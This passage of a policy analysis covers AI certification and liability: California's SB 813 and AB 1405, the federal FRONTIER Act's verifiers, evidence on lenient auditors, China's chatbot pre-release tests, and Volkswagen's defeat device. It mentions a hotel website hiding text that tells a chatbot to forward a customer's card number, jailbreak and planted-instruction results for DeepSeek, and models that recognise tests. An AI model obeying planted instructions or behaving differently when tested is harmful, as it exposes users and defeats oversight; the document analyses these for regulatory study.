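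The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for the April 29 hearing, described SB 813's proposed defense as near-total immunity. The defense would have covered companies that used a certified product as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis added that such a company would have a reason not to look for problems, since it could lose the defense only through intentional misconduct.

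The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, told the committee that probably only a few organizations were qualified to be certifiers and that Fathom was one of them. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have changed a certifier's plan. A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that the attorney general might therefore have to approve a certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

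The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense was unnecessary. If a certifier set good standards, a company could already tell a court that it had met them. If the standards were poor, injured people should not lose their claims because a company had met them. This seems to describe correctly how courts work, but it does not address the worry that courts sometimes hold careful companies liable by mistake.

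McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, limited to developers, that the developer had used reasonable care. This presumption was much weaker than the SAFETY Act's, because a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the hypothetical blood thinner case, the company's records of known errors would probably have been enough to overcome it.

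The revised bill also left each certifier to propose which model updates would require a new certificate, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Competition could have affected this choice too, because developers that frequently update their models would prefer a certifier that didn't require a new certificate for most updates.

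The bill stalled that year. In October, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a new version would reflect input from a variety of groups and change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). But the version of January 5, 2026 contained no legal protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes this version but doesn't give a reason for the removal. The protection was probably removed because lawyers and consumer groups strongly opposed it, and even the weak presumption was hard to defend to them.

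TechNet, a technology industry coalition, then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives." It had also opposed the earlier version, which included the legal protection, but the complaint was fair, because a developer would now pay for an assessment mainly to impress customers. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

### From tested models to internal controls

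The bill changed again in the Assembly. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version. A seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards. The minimum level covered compliance with state law. The advanced level was for AI systems that went well beyond the law and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety and reliability. Only specially designated verifiers would have assessed systems against the advanced level. This came close to certifying model behavior, since the verifier would have had to judge the risk of an AI system in operation.

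The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field to judge tests for all of them. The legislature later dropped the commission and both levels of standards. The previous version of the bill had auditors check whether an AI system met the safety, reliability and security requirements of state law, but the final version has them check the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

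| Version of SB 813 | Who approves verifiers | What verifiers examine | Effect in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Developers' care and their AI products | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Specific AI models and applications, and developers' care | Presumption that the developer used reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | AI models and applications, and companies' care | None |
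| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Whether AI systems go well beyond minimum standards | None |
| September 2026, enacted | Government Operations Agency | Mainly internal controls and processes | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

By the end, the bill had thus moved toward certifying process, as most of the other schemes do. Verifiers may still test behavior, because the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation. But the law does not require them to test any particular behavior, and it sets no pass mark.

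### What California's two laws do

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide what applicants must submit and how it will select, suspend or remove verifiers. Verifiers may charge their clients market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on any changes to their funding that affect their independence.

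No developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the statute makes the fact that someone performed an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. It provides no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption.

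The Assembly committee added that clause in July 2026 in response to comments from interested groups. It largely puts into law what the Consumer Attorneys had argued courts could do anyway. The clause refers to an audit having taken place but not to whether the company passed, so either side could use it.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. It became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Industry groups had opposed an earlier version, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The Assembly committee thought this explained why California had repeatedly considered requiring AI audits without enacting a requirement. If so, the two laws may matter most as preparation.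 Once the legislature knows who can audit AI well, it could require audits or attach a legal benefit to them.

TechNet warned that developers could face several conflicting sets of best practices because other states have taken up similar ideas. It cited Ohio's HB 628, which proposes independent verification organizations, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5. This is a weak objection to California's law because developers can ignore that law. It would be stronger if Ohio or another state offered a legal defense for meeting its own standard. A certificate from one state would not automatically help a developer in another state's courts, so a national company might need several certificates to get legal protection for one chatbot.

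### Who would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. He and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had released a discussion draft in June. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer's duties increase with its size. The revenue and spending figures below are totals over three years and include affiliated companies.

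| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

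The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, much as auditors will in Illinois. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether that framework is adequate and assessing the company's governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. A company could pass the audit by following an undemanding framework, but the verifier could still report that the framework is inadequate.

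The bill concerns only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Wrong medical answers would not count, even if they harmed thousands of people one at a time.

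### What counts as adequate

The verifier asks whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough protection to make the model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit a great deal of avoidable risk.

In an example with invented figures, a model brings $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model easily meets the bill's definition. If $50 million of extra security would cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall by $5 billion, 100 times the cost. Under Shavell's formula, which adds the cost of care to the expected harm, the extra security would clearly be justified, and a court applying negligence law might well find the company careless without it. Read literally, the bill's definition would not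 require it, because the benefits already exceeded the risk.

The Commerce Department could correct this. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments. Those rules could require a developer to adopt any precaution that clearly costs less than the harm it would prevent. The rules could also require tests of model behavior, since each verifier must propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a license.

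### Reports that expire

The verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to say whether it considers those steps adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill also requires the verifier to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds because of new information, new abilities or a material change to a model. For example, if a developer updates its model on March 1 and the verifier concludes on March 10 that the model's new hacking skills have made its safeguards inadequate, the report is due by March 17. If the developer receives it that day, it must reply to the verifier by March 24 and file its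 response with the Under Secretary by April 7.

This seven-day deadline is shorter than the RISE Act's 30 days, and the verifier would make the judgment instead of the developer. But the seven days begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so no deadline applies if the verifier never checks the model. In the example, customers could also use the updated model throughout March.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Violating either order could cost up to $10 million a day.

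A poor assessment has milder consequences if it does not reveal an imminent risk. The bill sets no fine for a poor assessment, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. It would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or seriously misleading the government in its response. The main pressure would probably come from publication, since customers, investors and lawyers could read the findings.

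### What developers would gain

The bill gives developers no immunity, defense or presumption in injury lawsuits. It would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers concerning public disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This would probably displace Illinois's audit requirement, though courts would have to decide what "new" covers. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, which appear to include ordinary negligence law. California's SB 813 might also survive, because it imposes no obligations on developers.

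Developers would also gain some protection from sudden government action. Federal officials, including the President, could use only the bill's emergency procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and could challenge a final order in court.

An injured person could therefore still sue the developer and, as with the Illinois audits, might use a critical report as evidence of carelessness. This is better for victims than a safe harbor, because a company has little reason to fix what an examiner finds if the examination can only help it in court.

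### Immunity for the verifier

The bill does protect verifiers. If a catastrophe occurs, nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. A city that lost $2 billion in property could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier's willful misconduct caused the loss.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, a verifier must have intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A verifier that skipped an important test to save money might not meet this definition. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand the verifier's internal files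 until the court had ruled on any early request to dismiss the case. A verifier that had complied with the bill and followed the Under Secretary's rules would not be liable.

There is a practical case for giving verifiers some protection. A verifier might earn $20 million a year and assess a model that could cause $20 billion of damage. No insurer is likely to cover all of that, and careful firms might refuse to do the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Victims would also have the developer to sue, since only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue need a verifier.

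Giving verifiers full immunity for careless work still seems excessive. German courts rejected a breast implant patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but she could at least ask a court whether it had been negligent. Congress could borrow from the SAFETY Act by requiring each verifier to carry, say, $50 million of insurance and capping its liability for careless work at that amount, so that it could survive a lawsuit.

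### What happened with TRUSTe

In its 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. The law on children's online privacy offers evidence about this risk, because it has combined private certifiers with a safe harbor for more than 20 years.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, restricts how websites collect information from children under 13. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. The law treats a website that follows approved guidelines as complying with the FTC's rules. The private program usually handles problems with its members itself, and those members avoid a formal FTC investigation. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, ran one of the approved programs.

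In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers by telling them it reviewed every certified company each year, when it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to give the FTC more detailed yearly information about its children's program. The skipped reviews involved TRUSTe's privacy seals in general, so the case does not show how many were for children's sites.

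In a later case, TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 in 2017 to settle allegations that it had not properly checked children's websites for hidden tracking technology. The state's attorney general found that for some clients, TRUSTe's scans had left out most or all of the pages meant for children.

Benjamin Edelman, then a researcher at Harvard, had already reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006) that 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy according to tests by SiteAdvisor, compared with 2.5% of other sites. His sample was a list of more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails to see whether spyware or spam followed.

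Out of 1,000 sites in each group, that would be 54 bad sites with a seal and 25 without one. Edelman argued that dubious sites gain a lot from a seal while honest, well-known sites gain little, so dubious sites are especially likely to apply if the certifier is not strict. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it is less likely to have arisen simply because certified sites did more business online.

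The study has limits. About 95% of the certified sites were fine, and TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software. A site could publish an honest privacy policy, follow it and still send a great deal of spam. But this mismatch also makes the study useful for judging AI certificates, because visitors saw a seal that suggested the site was trustworthy when the certifier had examined something narrower than the behavior they cared about.

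Edelman also studied BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and found that its certified sites were more trustworthy than TRUSTe's. So a stricter certifier could exist in this market, but competition did not force TRUSTe, the better-known one, to match its standards.

California's law is voluntary, so the developers that apply may not be the safest, a weakness it shares with TRUSTe's seal. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring all very large developers to take part, but they still have an incentive to choose a lenient verifier.

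### Would the threat of revocation be enough?

Supporters of verification rely heavily on the government's power to take away a verifier's license. In a statement from Fathom, Freedman argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes." The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write rules under which a verifier loses its license if it misleads the government about its methods, departs from them in ways that seriously weaken its work, loses its independence, or lets its methods become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if the models it verified lacked adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper correction that the developer did not make.

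That last rule is well designed because it gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems even when doing so will annoy the client. The difficulty is detecting leniency. Suppose that being lenient lets a verifier keep a client worth $2 million a year, and that losing its license would cost it $50 million in future profits. If only a catastrophe would expose its leniency, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year, leniency would cost it an average of $50,000 a year, so a verifier that cared only about money would be lenient.

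The calculation changes if the government checks the verifier's work. If officials repeated one assessment in ten and noticed leniency half the time, a lenient verifier would have a 5% chance of losing its license. That would cost it $2.5 million on average, more than it would gain from leniency. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings but does not require any, so the deterrent would depend largely on the department's budget and staff.

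The government might also hesitate to remove a verifier. Only a few companies would be large enough to need one, so there might be only two or three verifiers, and removing one could leave several developers without a required assessment. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are. In the COPPA program, Aristotle International withdrew in 2021, two decades after the program began, when FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

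### Changing who pays

An experiment in India suggests that independence rules can work if they change how auditors are hired and paid. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

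Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a pollution limit when it did not. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favorable report. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. It is also much easier to re-measure pollution than to reassess whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

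Even so, it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement produces bad audits and that a better one is possible. The FRONTIER Act keeps the usual arrangement by letting the developer choose the verifier, and it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules must ensure that a verifier is independent of the AI industry, which will be hard if the industry provides all of the verifier's income. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests funding evaluators with government money or through a shared fund. Congress could require very large developers to pay into such a fund and let the Under Secretary assign the verifiers.

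### Publishing how closely the auditor looked

Disclosure can make lenient verifiers easier to spot. Since 2025 the FTC has required COPPA programs to publish lists of their members, which lets researchers test certified sites much as Edelman did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish its own redacted copy of the verifier's report, although officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed too broad. Anthropic's framework would have the evaluator publish its own review, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. That seems safer, since a company has an interest in limiting how much of a critical report the public can read.

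Readers also need to know how thorough an examination was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Publishing the level would make it harder to pass off a quick examination as a thorough one. TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, looked the same to visitors whether or not anyone had carried out that year's review.

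Courts and legislatures could also use the levels. A judge might treat a brief audit as ordinary evidence, while a legislature might grant a presumption of reasonable care only to companies that had undergone a more demanding one. The level describes only how closely the auditor looked, so the company would also need a good result.

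## China's test of chatbot answers before public release

In China, a company generally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. A national standard sets out how to test them, with minimum numbers of questions and a required pass rate. Most American and European schemes examine a company's procedures or documents, so China's is a rare one in which market access depends partly on how the product behaves in tests. China also uses the same test to enforce political censorship, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a chatbot is safe.

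### The filing requirement

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or university uses only internally. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots and image generators.

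The Measures do not explicitly tell companies to wait for approval, and scholars have disagreed about whether the filing amounts to a license. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers described something close to a license. A company submits its own test results and gives officials accounts for questioning the chatbot before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details, partly because the procedure was informal and kept changing.

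The national regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and provincial offices pass filings up to it. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* puts the usual wait at two to five months. Companies had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total had reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

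Another 955 apps and functions had completed a simpler registration. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that this route is for services that directly call a model someone else has already filed. An app can therefore rely partly on another company's test, even though its own instructions and tools may change the model's answers.

A completed filing allows a company to operate but gives it no defense in court. The Measures hold the provider responsible for generated content as that content's producer. The filing resembles California's permits for self-driving cars, which also leave the company open to lawsuits.

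### The 31 risks and three tests

The Chinese standards committee TC260 published the first detailed version of the test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard with the same title and main thresholds, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The national standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

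| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
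| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

A developer writes a bank of questions about these risks and draws a random sample from it. The developer also uses two smaller banks to test whether the chatbot refuses the right questions. It must update the banks at least once a month.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Sample | Required result |
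| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

For the content test, people grade one sample, and software such as a keyword filter checks another. Each check must reach 90%.

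The test includes both questions a chatbot must refuse and questions it must answer, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail. The questions it must answer include ones about China's political system, history and customs, gender, and health. In samples of 300 questions of each kind, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. Examiners elsewhere could also test for both kinds of error. A medical chatbot that sent every patient to a doctor would make few dangerous mistakes but would be useless, so it helps that Utah counts how often Doctronic's AI refers a case unnecessarily.

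### Censorship and safety in one score

The standard mixes political content control with safety. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably count as a failure, as would advice that endangers someone's health. Because both lower the same score, an official who sees 93% cannot tell whether the failed answers were dangerous or merely unwelcome to the government.

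Political topics also receive more attention in the tests. Each risk in the first two categories needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for a risk such as endangering health, and the test of forbidden questions only has to cover those two categories. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft of the national standard, calls political censorship the "bottom line." In its earlier version, the committee told developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but included no test for these abilities. The national standard omits that passage.

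A single average score would be a problem even in a purely medical test. If a developer writes only the minimum of 20 questions about endangering health, those questions make up 1% of a bank of 2,000, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The chatbot could fail all ten and still pass with 99%. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this, but ten questions are far too few to base a pass mark on, so the sample would also have to be larger.

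### Who tests, and what happens after a failure

Developers normally run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire another organization, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. Under the 2024 version, at least three people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance must sign the report. A company that misses a requirement can explain why and describe how it will comply later, so missing the 90% mark does not automatically prevent a chatbot from launching.

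Officials then run their own tests and do not publish the questions or results. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reports that these tests include questions about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. Provincial offices often demand better results than the standard requires. The technology company NetEase has advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. A *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* gives larger figures, with 20,000 to 70,000 questions for the content test and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline.

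The second round, run by officials, matters because the developer writes, asks and grades the questions in the first. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Unlike the FDA with medical software, it does not clearly tell the developer to keep the final test questions out of training. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* also describes businesses that help developers prepare for the officials' questions, much as test-prep services help students.

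The 90% requirement is less lenient than it looks because it applies to the model's raw answers. Developers must also monitor what users type, and many filter the answers before users see them. If a model gave unacceptable answers to 10% of the test questions and a filter caught nine out of ten of those, users would see unacceptable answers to only 1% of the questions. Any legal protection should therefore depend on a test of the complete service, like the exam the FDA has proposed for medical AI. The developer would then have to keep the filter on and retest it after any change.

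A company can keep adjusting a chatbot that fails the officials' tests, so no failure is permanent, though some companies may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The government announces only the successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country and found that about 45% had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily failed, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of them and may never have planned a public release.

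Once a service is running, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. Authorities can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. In a 2026 campaign, officials took action against more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The state news agency also reported that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao and Ernie Bot, four of the country's main chatbots, had tightened their checks on training data and answers.

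Officials can also change what they allow. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen were removing user-created characters and assistants before new rules on humanlike AI took effect on July 15.

The standard requires developers to repeat their own assessment after an "important" update but does not define the term. The public registry is little help in tracking updates. For example, it lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models under a single entry.

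### What 900 passes out of 1,000 can establish

A sample gives only an estimate of the true pass rate, the share of answers that would pass if a tester could ask every question of the same kind. For a measured rate *p* and a sample of *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true pass rate lies roughly between 88% and 92%. The chatbot has met the Chinese requirement, but its true pass rate is about as likely to be below 90% as above it. A cautious regulator could require the lower end of the range to be above 90%, which would take about 920 passes.

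A lenient rule becomes weaker if developers can repeat the test. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of getting 900 or more passes. If its developer drew five fresh samples and reported only the best, that chance would rise to about 60%. An examiner should therefore count every attempt, including unreported ones.

Grading errors can matter more than sampling errors. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's answers are unacceptable and the company's graders overlook a quarter of them. The measured pass rate would be about 91% instead of 88%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Graders can agree fairly easily on the maximum dose of a common painkiller, but they will find it much harder to agree on whether an answer harms the national image.

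### What zero failures can establish

A perfect score still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* questions is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In 100 million conversations with one answer each, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures.

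| Questions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 70,000 | About 0.004% | About 4,300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true number of failures may be much lower, even zero. But a legislature that gave developers immunity after a perfect score on 1,000 questions would risk 300,000 uncompensated failures. Software can easily ask three million questions, but the answers also have to be graded, and software that grades them may have an error rate far higher than one in a million.

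### When the questions do not resemble real use

These calculations work only if the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. The Chinese questions are not, because developers write them about 31 risks, while many users want help with homework or dinner. Suppose 1% of conversations involve one of those risks and the chatbot fails in 10% of those conversations. It would then fail in 0.1% of all conversations, or 100,000 out of 100 million, so a score of 90% would make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. In other situations, the same score would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

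A chatbot that fails on 0.3% of answers has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in a conversation with 50 answers, if each failure is independent. In practice, failures aren't independent, because the chatbot takes earlier messages into account. A user who has spent an hour explaining why he wants to stop taking his medication may get a different answer than a tester would get by asking about it once. An examiner also couldn't try every possible conversation. If a user could reply in 20 ways at each of ten points, there would be about 10 trillion conversations to test.

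Examiners can have actors or other AI systems hold long conversations with the chatbot and measure how often it fails. This would be worth doing, but the result would depend on how closely those conversations resembled real ones.

Some chatbots can use tools to read email, run programs or buy things. Their actions may cause harm even if everything they write is acceptable. Tools also expose chatbots to text from strangers. For example, a chatbot might book 1,000 hotel rooms without a problem during testing, but one hotel could later hide text on its website instructing the chatbot to forward the customer's credit card number. The Chinese standard calls for providers to monitor for such attacks, but its pass rate does not measure whether the chatbot resists them.

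A random sample estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but hostile users search for failures. Suppose a dangerous request succeeds with one phrasing in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random phrasings has only about a 10% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who uses software to try 50,000 has a more than 99% chance, and can then post the phrasing online for others to use.

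The 2025 standard doesn't require red-team testing of the chatbot's answers. Bit Wise notes that a model could meet the draft's targets and still give a forbidden answer to someone who claims to be doing academic research. That example was fictional, and Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese chatbots resisted such simple tricks. Under the 2024 version, providers were supposed to use other defenses too, such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Suspensions would slow down an attacker with one account, but they wouldn't stop someone running a downloaded copy of the model privately.

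### Independent tests of Chinese models

Outside researchers have found that the main Chinese chatbots follow political rules. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three chatbots, including Baidu's chatbot and Alibaba's Qwen, by asking them the same questions in Chinese from accounts with their location set to New York City. All three kept strictly to the government's position on sensitive subjects.

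*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compares how Chinese and American models respond to 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked many times. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused roughly a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' refusal rates would be far above China's 5% limit if these were questions that a chatbot must answer. But the developers may have put many of them on their lists of questions to refuse, in which case refusing them would help the models pass.

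A model that obeys political rules can still be easy to misuse. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when researchers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. In simulated tasks with tools, AI agents based on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the researchers had planted.

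The center's results show that a company can complete the filing, and even help write the national standard, as DeepSeek did, while its model remains easy to misuse. The center tested downloaded models without the filters used in DeepSeek's public service in China, so the results do not show that the service would have failed the Chinese test. The center also belongs to a government that wants American AI to succeed.

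### Which behaviors a test can certify

| What a test can do | Behavior | What the result means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify it well | Accuracy on common questions in one field, such as drug combinations | An error rate with a known margin |
| Certify it well | Refusing one fixed set of requests and answering another | Two refusal rates, which also reveal excessive caution |
| Only bound it | Rare, serious errors in ordinary use | A maximum rate, which falls as the number of questions rises |
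| Only bound it | Resistance to known attacks | A minimum estimate of what attackers can achieve |
| Not yet reach it | Resistance to attacks that nobody has invented | No reliable rate |
| Not yet reach it | Safety over months of conversation, or with tools added later | No reliable rate |
| Not yet reach it | Ordinary behavior of a model that recognizes tests | No reliable rate, unless the examiner can make the test look like ordinary use |

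Behaviors can move up this table as methods improve. For example, examiners could bound the risk of long conversations if developers gave them a random sample of real ones with the users' names removed. The sample would have to come from the version being tested, and it would still contain few examples of the rarest failures.

The woman in the invented case asked a short question on a common subject, so a test could have covered it. Suppose an independent examiner collected 5,000 real questions about drug combinations, kept them secret from the developer and put them to the complete service. If pharmacists found 20 dangerous answers, the measured rate would be 0.4%, and the true rate would probably be between about 0.25% and 0.6%. A legislature could compare this rate with the error rate of pharmacists answering the same questions, and perhaps lower the damages for claims about drug combinations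 if the service does better.

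## Cheating on certification tests: Volkswagen and AI models

A test result is useful only if the product behaves the same way outside the test. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. The company cheated even though its certificates only allowed it to sell the cars and did not protect it from lawsuits.

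### How the software worked

American regulators tested emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place. The car followed a drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds and stops that the government had published. The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine to meet stricter American emission limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realized that they could not both meet the NOx limit and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognized the published test drive cycles. When the car's movements matched one, the software ran the emission controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them. American law calls such software a defeat device.

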